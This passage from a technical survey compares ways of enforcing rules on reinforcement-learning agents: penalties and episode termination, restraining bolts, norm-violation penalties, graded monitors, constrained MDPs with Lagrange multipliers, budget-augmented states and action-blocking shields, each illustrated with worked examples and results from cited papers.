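| Violation edge | Short route, γ = 0.9, no step cost | Clean route preferred if | Short route, no discounting, step cost 0.2 | Clean route preferred if |
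|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with zero | 0 | always | −0.6 | never |
| End with penalty B | −0.81B | always | −0.6 − B | B > 0.8 |
| End with minus infinity | −∞ | always | −∞ | always |
| Charge B and continue | 0.59 − 0.81B | B > 0.34 | −0.2 − B | B > 1.2 |

Ending the episode removes all later rewards and penalties. This deters an agent that expects to earn more, but benefits one that expects only further penalties. A designer can remove this incentive to violate by continuing the episode after a violation, with the step penalties but without the delivery reward. With a limit of 20 steps, the violating run then has a total reward of −4, and the agent takes the clean route without any extra violation penalty. These thresholds apply to one small map, and general bounds on B require assumptions about the whole environment.

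A penalty of minus infinity gives the right answer in both versions of the example, but it is awkward for standard algorithms. Q-learning moves its estimate x a fraction α of the way towards each new target y, so the new estimate is x + α(y − x). A single violation sets the estimate for that action to minus infinity, and no later experience can raise it. If a slippery floor makes an otherwise safe step break a decoration once in a thousand attempts, the agent will permanently reject that step. If every route has such a step, every route has an expected return of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

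A penalty also needs a task reward, since an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) tests this by penalizing agents for actions a program can check, such as running a destructive command. Task success fell to zero in every training run when the agents learned only from the penalty. Agents trained only on the outcome reward solved the tasks but often broke the rules.

### Should a violation end the episode?

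*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues for ending the episode whenever the agent violates a constraint. The agent then spends less time on bad runs and has fewer policies to search. It also doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never breaks the constraints.

*CaT* (2024), a study of walking robots, argues against strict termination. An agent whose episodes always end at the first violation gets little chance to learn to recover from one, and the threat may discourage useful exploration. It proposes instead ending the agent's future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation, while the simulated robot keeps moving. In the discounted coffee example, a termination probability p reduces the short route's return to (1 − p) × 0.59, so the agent takes the clean route once p exceeds about 0.47.

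*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) achieves much the same effect without randomness. It multiplies future rewards by exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how severely the violation counts. For a violation of size 1, the agent in the example takes the clean route once λ exceeds about 0.63.

Robotics researchers still use this approach. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts it partly because it can handle many different constraints with little tuning. The method divides each violation by a running estimate of that constraint's largest recent violation, so no constraint dominates just because its units produce large numbers. Each constraint also has a maximum termination probability, which is 1 for hard constraints and lower for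 those that leave the agent room to recover.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) concludes that a hard constraint permits no trade-off against the task's return, because any violation removes all later reward. The coffee example shows that this depends on the rewards. An agent that would otherwise receive only step penalties gains by violating the constraint, because the violation removes those penalties. An agent near the end of its task has little future reward to lose.

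### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can learn to follow a rule about things it cannot observe. A restraining bolt, named after a Star Wars device that limits what droids do, is a separate component with its own sensors and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ). Each φᵢ is a formula in LTLf or a more expressive related logic, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it.

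The agent and the bolt interact in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and its sensors give it a new state s.
2. The bolt's sensors determine which of the events in its formulas are true, and the bolt updates the automaton for each formula.
3. The bolt sends the agent the current automaton states q and any reward it has earned.
4. The agent chooses its next action from the pair ⟨q, s⟩.

The agent observes its progress on each formula, but not what the bolt's sensors detected. The same bolt can work with different agents, and its designer needs to know only the rough size of an agent's own rewards to scale the bolt's rewards.

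One experiment trained two agents on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. One agent could only move the paddle, while the other could also fire at the bricks. Both observed the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, but not the bricks. The bolt detected the bricks and rewarded the agents for clearing the columns from left to right. Both agents learned to do this with the same bolt. The firing agent trained for five minutes on a 4 × 6 wall, and the other for an hour on a 4 × 5 wall.

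In another experiment, a simulated robot at a cocktail party had to serve each of two guests exactly one drink and one snack, without giving alcohol to minors. The robot's own reward came from delivering any item to anyone, and it had no information about the guests' ages or what they had already received. With the bolt, it learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation.

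Episodes ended when the agent satisfied the specification, made it impossible to satisfy or reached its action limit, so an agent that violated the specification lost its remaining rewards. The researchers also gave part of the bolt's reward early, for progress through the automaton. They chose training times long enough for a compliant policy to emerge in every problem. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn such rules, but not how often training fails within a fixed amount of training.

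De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy from ⟨q, s⟩ alone, but the proof seems to need an extra assumption. They drop the bolt's current features because the next automaton state depends only on the current automaton state and the next features. But the current features may still help to predict the next ones. In the party example, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat should not receive alcohol. If the guests swapped seats before each episode, the robot would have to guess where the minor was sitting, because it could not work this out from its position and the automaton state.

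The researchers do not claim that the bolt guarantees compliance, even after training, since the bolt's owner may ask for something the agent cannot do. Formally checking a trained policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, which the method lets designers do without. Later "preemptive" restraining bolts block actions instead of rewarding compliance.

### Norms and duties that follow a violation

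Laws and social norms often include rules about what to do after someone has broken another rule. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to order more medicine. The duty to order more is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when the agent has violated another obligation.

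A terminal violation state cannot represent this duty, because the episode ends before the agent can place the order. A violation state with no further rewards or penalties also fails, because it gives the agent no reason to order more. Combining both duties in one formula does not help either. "The cabinet is always full, and whenever it is not, the agent orders more" becomes permanently false as soon as the cabinet is not full, even if the agent then orders more. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) recognises this limitation in its own method and suggests penalties that depend on how many norms the agent violates.

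Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), adapt restraining bolts to handle such cases. They explain that rewarding compliance can backfire. An agent satisfies a rule such as "do not cut wood" at every step when it cuts none, so the bolt keeps rewarding it just for letting time pass.

Their example is a merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant gets a reward of 50 for collecting an item and 100 for selling it, and the bolt adds a reward of r for each step that complies with a ban on cutting wood. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where it can fight off bandits and continue, or make futile attempts to escape. After 15 attempts it receives a penalty of 50. With γ = 0.9, no value of r works, because r must exceed 103.1 for obeying the ban to give a higher return than cutting wood,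 but must be below 60.0 or the merchant will get a higher return by staying with the bandits.

The lower limit assumes that the merchant loses r only once for cutting wood. Under the original bolt, "never cut wood" stays false after the first violation, so the merchant would lose r at every later step too. The lower limit would then be about 22, and a reward of 40, for example, would work. But if the merchant could stay with the bandits indefinitely, the upper limit would fall to about 21.6 and again no value would work. The problem is real, but whether it rules out every reward depends on how often the penalty applies and how long the merchant can stay with the bandits.

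Neufeld and colleagues solve this problem by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. For each norm, they write a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and attach a negative reward to it. An agent that waits around therefore earns nothing from the bolt. After most kinds of violation, the automaton returns to its initial state, so the agent incurs the penalty again if it repeats the violation.

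Separate penalties make it possible to encode contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another rule has been broken. In one case study, a merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 if it then fails to hand over its goods when bandits attack. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area but could choose whether to enter a second. It handed over its goods in the first and avoided the second, even though that route offered more resources. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it had already broken the rule.

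The same approach can handle exceptions. A penalty of 100 for cutting wood, combined with a reward of 100 if the merchant has no wood yet, lets the merchant cut wood exactly once. A penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market by sunset makes the merchant take a shorter and less profitable route. All these results come from a small grid where the merchant trained for 5,000 episodes per case. They show that the penalties can express the norms, but the researchers chose their sizes by trial and error.

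### Graded monitors

Neufeld and colleagues give different norms different penalties, but each norm is still either broken or unbroken. Adalat and Belardinelli replace this with a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Their labelling function gives each proposition a value in that range, and the monitor combines the values as follows:

- "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ
- "φ and ψ" is the lower of the two values
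- "φ or ψ" is the higher of the two values
- "always φ" is the lowest value of φ so far
- "eventually φ" is the highest value of φ so far.

The monitor stores running values in registers and, at each step, multiplies the formula's current value by a weight to produce a reward. After a safety violation, a fixed reward replaces the rewards from all the monitors, not only the one whose formula the agent broke.

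In Cartpole, for example, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. A graded monitor gives "balanced" a value of 1 when the pole is upright, 0.52 at 0.1 radians, and 0 at the limit of 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees), so the agent loses reward before the pole reaches the limit. A Boolean monitor gives every angle below that limit the same value. But the graded value of "always balanced" is the lowest value of "balanced" so far, so one early wobble to 0.1 radians caps it at 0.52 for the rest of the run, even if the agent straightens the pole immediately.

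Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, Boolean monitors and hand-written reward functions in 12 environments. The table shows the average task completion over training, on a scale they defined separately for each environment.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
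| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

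The graded monitor did better than the Boolean one in 11 environments. It did worse in Frozen Lake, contrary to the paper's claim that it "consistently matches or outperforms" the Boolean monitor. The hand-written reward did best in nine environments.

The largest gain is in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height. However, the graded monitor there also had an additional formula that rewarded speed, and its weight for reaching the target was 50 instead of 10, so the gain can't be attributed to grading alone. In Cartpole, the completion score averages the same graded quantities that the graded monitor uses as rewards, which may favour that monitor.

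Grading made little difference in the tasks closest to the office example. In Cliff Walking and the three safety gridworlds (Island Navigation, Conveyor Belt and Sokoban), it raised task completion by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is often a poor measure of progress on a grid, because it doesn't account for obstacles and can lead the agent towards a dead end.

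## The case for keeping the constraint separate from the reward

A penalty subtracts reward for each violation, and the designer has to find the penalty size that makes the agent behave acceptably. With a constrained MDP (CMDP), the designer instead specifies how much violation is acceptable. The agent receives a cost signal alongside its reward and has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a limit.

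### Limits and multipliers

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a, s′) and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it enters the violation state, and no other costs. Without discounting, its expected total cost is the probability that it breaks the rule during a run. A limit of d = 0.01 therefore lets it break a decoration in at most 1% of runs, and no edge of a reward machine can enforce such a limit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a violation on step 12 adds only 0.31 to the cost, so a limit of 0.1 would let the agent break the rule at that step in almost a third of its runs.

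The usual way to solve a CMDP starts from its Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is a price per unit of cost. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. A primal-dual method trains the agent on this adjusted reward and updates the price as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. With η = 10 and a limit of 0.1, a measured violation rate of 0.3 raises λ by 2, and a rate of 0.05 lowers it by 0.5. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ stays at its initial value.

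### An example with two policies

Suppose policy A earns 1 and breaks the rule with probability 0.2, policy B earns 0 and never breaks it, and the probability of breaking the rule may not exceed 0.1. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between A and B earns 0.5 on average and breaks the rule with probability 0.1. This is the best permitted policy, since using A more often would exceed the limit.

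The table shows the expected return of each option when the agent instead pays a fixed penalty for a violation.

| Penalty | Policy A | Policy B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The agent chooses A if the penalty is below 5 and B if it is above 5. At exactly 5, the agent is indifferent between A, B and every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the limit, so the equal mixture is not the only best choice under any fixed penalty.

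A changing multiplier gets closer. With η = 10, each round of training with A raises λ by 1 and each round with B lowers it by 1. λ rises from 0 until it passes 5, the agent switches to B, λ falls, and the agent switches back. Over many rounds the agent uses each policy about half the time, but it ends training with either A or B.

This complicates a common guarantee. According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a CMDP has zero duality gap under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Zero duality gap means that, at the best Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian has the same value as the best permitted policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) infers that, given unlimited data, primal-dual training converges to the optimal policy. In the example, B satisfies Slater's condition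 and both values are 0.5, yet the agent never settles on the mixture.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the optimal policy, so both fixed penalties and classical primal-dual methods can fail. To address this, they include the multiplier in the agent's state and keep updating it while the trained agent acts. The agent then continues to alternate between A and B, and they prove that its actions follow the optimal policy.

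A high multiplier at the optimum also means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes. Here the multiplier is 5, so raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the best return by 0.05.

The example counts against fixed penalties only because the limit allows some violations. If the limit were zero, B would be the only permitted policy, and any penalty above 5 would make it optimal.

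### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue more broadly that, in deep learning generally, a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement.

The first reason for keeping the constraint separate is that the penalised problem and the constrained one can have different solutions. Suppose x lies between 0 and π/2, and the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. Minimising cos x + c·sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which violates the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which is stricter than necessary. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and the correct point is worse than both. The problem is less severe in reinforcement learning because an agent can choose between policies at random, so with the right penalty weight the correct mixture at least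 ties with the policies it combines.

A multiplier can find the correct point in this example, but the simple update above fails to converge. Ramirez and colleagues had to use a PI controller, which responds to both the current violation and the accumulated total, with enough damping to stop the multiplier from oscillating.

Advocates of keeping the constraint separate also argue that penalty coefficients are hard to tune. A coefficient has no meaning by itself because it only weights one quantity against others, which may be in different units. Its effect on behaviour is often nonlinear, and a value that works for one task may fail on another. A designer with several constraints also has to choose all the coefficients jointly. A limit such as "one run in ten", by contrast, is in the same units as the requirement.

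Researchers tested 20 penalty coefficients, spanning six orders of magnitude, on a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When the researchers used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15, so the test shows that penalties are harder to tune but doesn't rule out that one would work.

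Robotics provides similar evidence. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up. They set the reward to zero and wrote the whole task as constraints, such as a final joint angle within 0.001 radians of the target and a zero probability of falling over. The multipliers then acted as self-adjusting weights. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the same policy worked on the real machine. Policies trained with five hand-written reward functions all failed to reach the target pose, although the researchers do not claim that every reward function would fail.

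The third reason is accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot breaks decorations in more than one run in ten, and raising that limit to two in ten clearly relaxes the rule. Lowering the violation penalty from 8 to 6 may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

### What a limit leaves open

Someone still has to choose the limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a preference better than a requirement, especially when there is no clear threshold.

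A limit on expected cost also permits some violations, and it doesn't control how they are distributed. With a limit of 25, an agent complies even if it incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the hundredth. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object that an optimal policy may therefore combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

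*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes two alternatives. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, and the other constraint limits the expected excess over the threshold. The agent above has a 1% probability of exceeding 25, so it would pass a chance constraint of 5%. Its expected excess is 0.01 × 2,475 = 24.75, so it would fail any strict limit on the excess.

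The wording of a probability limit also matters. One constraint from Ishihara and colleagues limits the probability of an event "during an episode", but its formula adds up a term for every step. Ignoring discounting, an agent that steps on a decoration once in every 100-step run satisfies a 1% limit even though it breaks the rule in every run.

A designer can rule out violations by setting the limit to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. But the cost can then never be below the limit, so the multiplier can never fall and Slater's condition fails. The multiplier becomes a penalty that grows with every violation, much like the barrier rewards the method was meant to replace. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add a small tolerance to their limit partly so that the multiplier can fall.

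Multipliers also react late. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how an agent behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small, becomes too cautious once the multiplier has grown large, and may swing between the two. The paper's method temporarily adds to the multiplier while the agent is over the limit. The added amount increases with the size of the violation, but is smaller where a slight change of policy has a large effect on the cost, to keep the agent from overshooting.

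Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires each small policy update to keep an upper bound on the cost within the limit, instead of relying on a slowly changing penalty weight. The drawback is that every update involves computationally intensive matrix calculations. Belouadah and colleagues cite benchmark results in which simpler methods do as well or better.

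### Machines that output costs

A finite machine's edges can output costs instead of rewards, which lets a CMDP limit violations that depend on history. For "never enter the office before collecting coffee", the designer would replace the penalty −B with a cost of 1 and limit the expected total cost. The agent still needs the machine's state as part of its input because the cost depends on history.

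Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A translation function turns each step into a symbol, a finite automaton reads the symbol and updates its state, and a cost function assigns a cost to the new state. One of their automata forbids dithering, which means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. No single move breaks this rule, so assigning the cost requires a memory of the last few moves.

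A cost that appears only at the violation gives the agent no warning. The researchers therefore added a smaller cost for moving to automaton states from which a violation tends to follow soon, and reduced the cost for moving away from them. Each state has a potential of (½)^(t/b), where t is the expected number of steps until a violation and b is a baseline. With a baseline of 40 steps, a state 80 steps from a violation has a potential of 0.25 and one 40 steps away has 0.5. Moving from the first to the second adds a cost of about 0.25 times a scaling factor.

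The experiments used 12 Safety Gym environments, where simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. All agents used the same multiplier method with a cost limit of 25, but only some received the automaton's state. Those agents finished training with fewer violations in nine environments and accumulated less cost during training in 11. Their returns were higher in seven and lower in five. The warning costs helped only when the weight on costs was small.

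These results provide little evidence about memory. The automaton in Safety Gym tracked the distance to the nearest hazard in ten bands, and contact with a hazard depends only on the current position. The agents probably benefited from a useful summary of the danger. Quint and colleagues did test rules about sequences of moves in the Atari games, but they enforced those rules with fixed penalties instead of a multiplier.

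### Hard constraints on infinite runs

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) considers constraints that the agent must satisfy with probability 1. The constraints are ω-regular properties, the counterpart of regular languages for infinite runs, which include both "never d" and "visit A infinitely often". The task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return among those that meet this requirement.

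For a pure safety property such as "never d", an optimal policy exists if the agent can satisfy the property, and some ordinary reward function leads to it. For other properties there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step at its desk, must eventually visit a charger, and earns nothing after it leaves the desk. With γ = 0.9, leaving after k steps gives a return of 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ). Staying one step longer always increases the return, but staying forever breaks the rule, so no policy is optimal.

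Zeitler and colleagues prove that a policy can still come as close as desired to the best possible return. The policy pursues reward for a fixed number of steps, avoiding any state from which it could no longer guarantee satisfying the constraint, and then acts to satisfy it. At the desk, leaving after 50 steps gives a return of 9.95 out of a possible 10. If the MDP is known, an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

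For learning, they convert the problem back into an ordinary reward with a large penalty for a safety violation or a missed target. They compared this with CPO, which received the unmodified reward and a separate cost, in three simulated flying tasks. An aircraft following a leader had to reach a target region safely, and it earned reward for using an experimental controller. In the last task, two aircraft had to keep visiting the same region without colliding. The table shows how often the best policy from each method satisfied the constraint.

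| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, PPO algorithm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty, SAC algorithm | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate cost, CPO | 100% | 0% | 12% |

The penalty did well, but the comparison was uneven. CPO was slow, so it trained for about 2 million steps while the other methods trained for about 8 million, and in one task its reward was still changing when training stopped. SAC's failure in the last task also shows that the choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as how the constraint is encoded.

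### Putting the remaining budget in the state

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over runs, so the agent has no reason to become more careful in a run that has already gone badly. *Saute RL* (2022) changes this by treating the limit as a budget for each run and including the remaining budget in the agent's state. An agent with a budget of two broken decorations can take the shortcut twice and then must take the clean route. The objective becomes infinitely bad if the agent exceeds the budget, which is meant to keep every run within it with probability 1.

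When all violations count equally, a barrier reward on a reward machine can encode a limit on them, with one state for each number of violations still allowed. A finite machine cannot track a continuous quantity such as fuel this way, because the remaining amount can take infinitely many values.

Choosing the initial budget at random during training lets the agent learn one policy for a range of budgets. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) instead varies the initial budget on a schedule, which can reduce violations during training. A separate controller or a second learning algorithm sets the schedule. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* combines a record of the cost so far with reward penalties to handle limits on expected cost, chance constraints and limits on the excess in one framework.

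### Turning constraints into terminations

Another intermediate design is to end the agent's future rewards with some probability after a violation. The designer states each constraint in physical units, such as a maximum joint torque, but doesn't need a multiplier or a separate estimate of future costs.

*CaT* found that the termination probability has to be graded. A simulated walking robot learned nothing when every violation ended the episode, perhaps because an untrained robot always violates something and never receives useful feedback. *SoloParkour* (2024) therefore starts with low termination probabilities for its soft constraints and raises them during training, so that the robot can discover agile movements first.

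The termination probability at each step is the largest of the probabilities for the individual constraints, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* explains. If three violations would give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the result is 0.3. A robot that is already breaking one constraint badly therefore doesn't raise its termination probability by breaking others mildly.

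Terminations also shrink negative rewards, so a violation can increase the agent's total reward, as with the step penalties in the coffee example. *SoloParkour* avoids this by adding a bonus of 0.5 per step and replacing negative totals with zero. The lunar study rewrites its penalties as rewards that are never negative. Its robot never violated a hard constraint and spent up to ten times less time violating soft constraints than an unconstrained one. Some soft violations remain by design, since the agent will accept a small risk of termination if the extra reward outweighs it. In this respect, the maximum termination probability works much like a penalty coefficient.

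### A comparison from 2026

Moghimi and Ávila Pires combined a multiplier with a budget in the state, and limited the expected excess over the budget instead of the expected cost. They tested their agent, UCP, on six velocity tasks and 16 navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, which sets a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. They compared it with alternatives including standard multipliers, PI-style multipliers, Sauté RL and early termination. They trained each agent five times and tested it on 1,000 episodes after each run. UCP matched or beat the alternatives on every velocity task and beat them all on every navigation task.

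A more detailed test examines the parts of the design separately on one navigation task, in which a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. All five agents had a budget of 25.

| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier only | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Budget in state | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
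| Budget in state, limit on excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Budget in state, random budgets in training | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP (all three features) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The agent with only a multiplier met the benchmark's limit of 25 on average but exceeded it in almost three out of ten episodes. Showing the agent its remaining budget did not help on its own. Limiting the excess reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 32.6% to 0.7%, but also lowered the return by 18%. UCP exceeded the budget in more than 0.7% of episodes, but the same trained agent can work with different budgets.

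The handling of constraints explains less of the lead over earlier methods than the overall results suggest. For earlier methods that stayed within the cost limit on this task, the best returns the researchers cite are 29.1 for one that plans with a learned model of the environment and 22.1 for one without a model. Their own agent reached 36.7 with only a multiplier, so much of the improvement must come from the underlying learning algorithm and its tuning.

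## The case for blocking forbidden actions

Penalties, cost limits and terminations all respond to violations, so an agent usually has to break a rule before it can learn to obey it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a car or a chemical plant that learns while it operates. Researchers who favour filters want to prevent every violation, including the first. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) include in their definition of safe reinforcement learning the requirement that the agent satisfy the specification during training as well as afterwards.

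Avoiding violations during training also has a practical benefit. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) point out that a robot that runs out of battery or hits something has to wait for a person to rescue it. They want robots to train for long periods without such help.

A shield is a component that removes or replaces actions that could break the specification. The reward then only has to describe the task.

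### How to build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield in four steps:

1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton, a finite automaton that reads observations and actions and moves to an error state when the agent breaks the rule. This works only for safety properties, where a violation happens at a definite step.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, called the abstraction, which specifies which observations can follow which actions. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities or rewards, but it must allow everything the real environment can do.
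3. Combine the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. The environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state.
4. Find the winning region, and in each state allow only the actions that are sure to keep the game inside it.

The winning region contains the states from which the agent can avoid error states forever, whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines safe states the same way. An algorithm can find the region by discarding the error states, then repeatedly discarding every state in which the agent has no action that is sure to avoid the discarded ones, until no such states remain.

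This lets the shield act well before a violation. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a shield that only checked whether the next step goes over would act too late.

The main example in the paper is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The level must stay above 0 and below 100, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it was allowed to close the valve, and the level would reach 100. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

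The designer only needs to model the parts of the environment that affect safety. In the tank example, the agent's task is to save energy, but the abstraction omits energy use. The game has 602 states, and a computer built the shield in less than a second.

### A shield for the coffee task

The safety automaton for "never break a decoration" has one ordinary state and one error state, which corresponds to the reward machine's violation state. The abstraction is the floor plan, including where each move leads and which cells contain decorations. If every move goes where the agent intends, every cell without a decoration is in the winning region, because the agent can always step back to where it came from. In the violating run described earlier, the shield would have removed the agent's second move, which crossed a decoration, and left the route across bare floor available.

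Suppose three cells in a row have a polished floor. An agent that steps onto them slides one cell at a time towards a vase at the far end, whatever action it takes. The first round of elimination discards the polished cell next to the vase, the second discards the middle cell, and the third discards the remaining one. The shield then blocks the step onto the polished floor, even though none of the three cells contains a decoration.

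The designer still needs the reward machine to get the agent to deliver coffee, because "eventually coffee, then the office" is not a safety property and the shield doesn't enforce that part of the formula. But as long as the floor plan is accurate, the shield always keeps the agent out of the violation state, so the size of the penalty for entering it no longer matters.

### Filtering before or after the agent's choice

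A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

With a preemptive shield, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge. The agent generally needs the shield's state as part of its input, for the same reason it needs the state of a reward machine. A post-posed shield also works with an already trained policy that has no access to the shield.

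When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer must choose a reward for the action the agent originally proposed. The designer can assign a penalty, which lets the agent learn from mistakes that never reach the environment, or the reward for the replacement action, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that under either option the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to remain in place after training.

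"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" tested shields, which block unsafe actions, in two gridworlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and a water tank. In the smaller gridworld, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but one without the large penalty did. In the larger gridworld, only one shielded agent found the best path. It submitted three actions in order of preference, so that the shield could pick the first safe one, and it received no penalty for the actions the shield rejected. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not change the score.

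These tests show that a shield does not have to slow learning. However, the abstractions of both gridworlds were exact, which is much easier to achieve on a small grid than in a building.

### Rules about the past

In the worst case, the time needed to build a shield grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) avoids both this growth and the abstraction by having the designer write one formula for each action. The agent can take an action only if that action's formula is currently true.

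The formulas are in pure-past linear temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier steps of the run. "Yesterday φ" means that φ was true one step ago. "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every step after that. To enforce the rule "never enter the office before collecting coffee", a designer could allow the agent to move north only if the next cell north is not the office or the agent has already collected coffee.

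The mask needs only the current features and the truth values of its subformulas at the previous step, so it does not have to store the whole run. For example, "coffee at some point" is true now if the agent is collecting coffee now or if the formula was true one step earlier.

The paper's claim of linear overhead refers to the number of features that describe a state. A mask with ten subformulas adds at most ten true-or-false features, but these can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values. A neural network would need at most ten more inputs, while a learner that stores a separate value for every state and action could need a table 1,024 times as large. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states grows exponentially.

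They also prove that the mask does not prevent the agent from learning an optimal safe policy, where "safe" means permitted by the mask. The theorem assumes that the mask always permits at least one action. It still holds if a badly written formula blocks a harmless shortcut, which can stop the agent from learning the best policy that the designer would have accepted.

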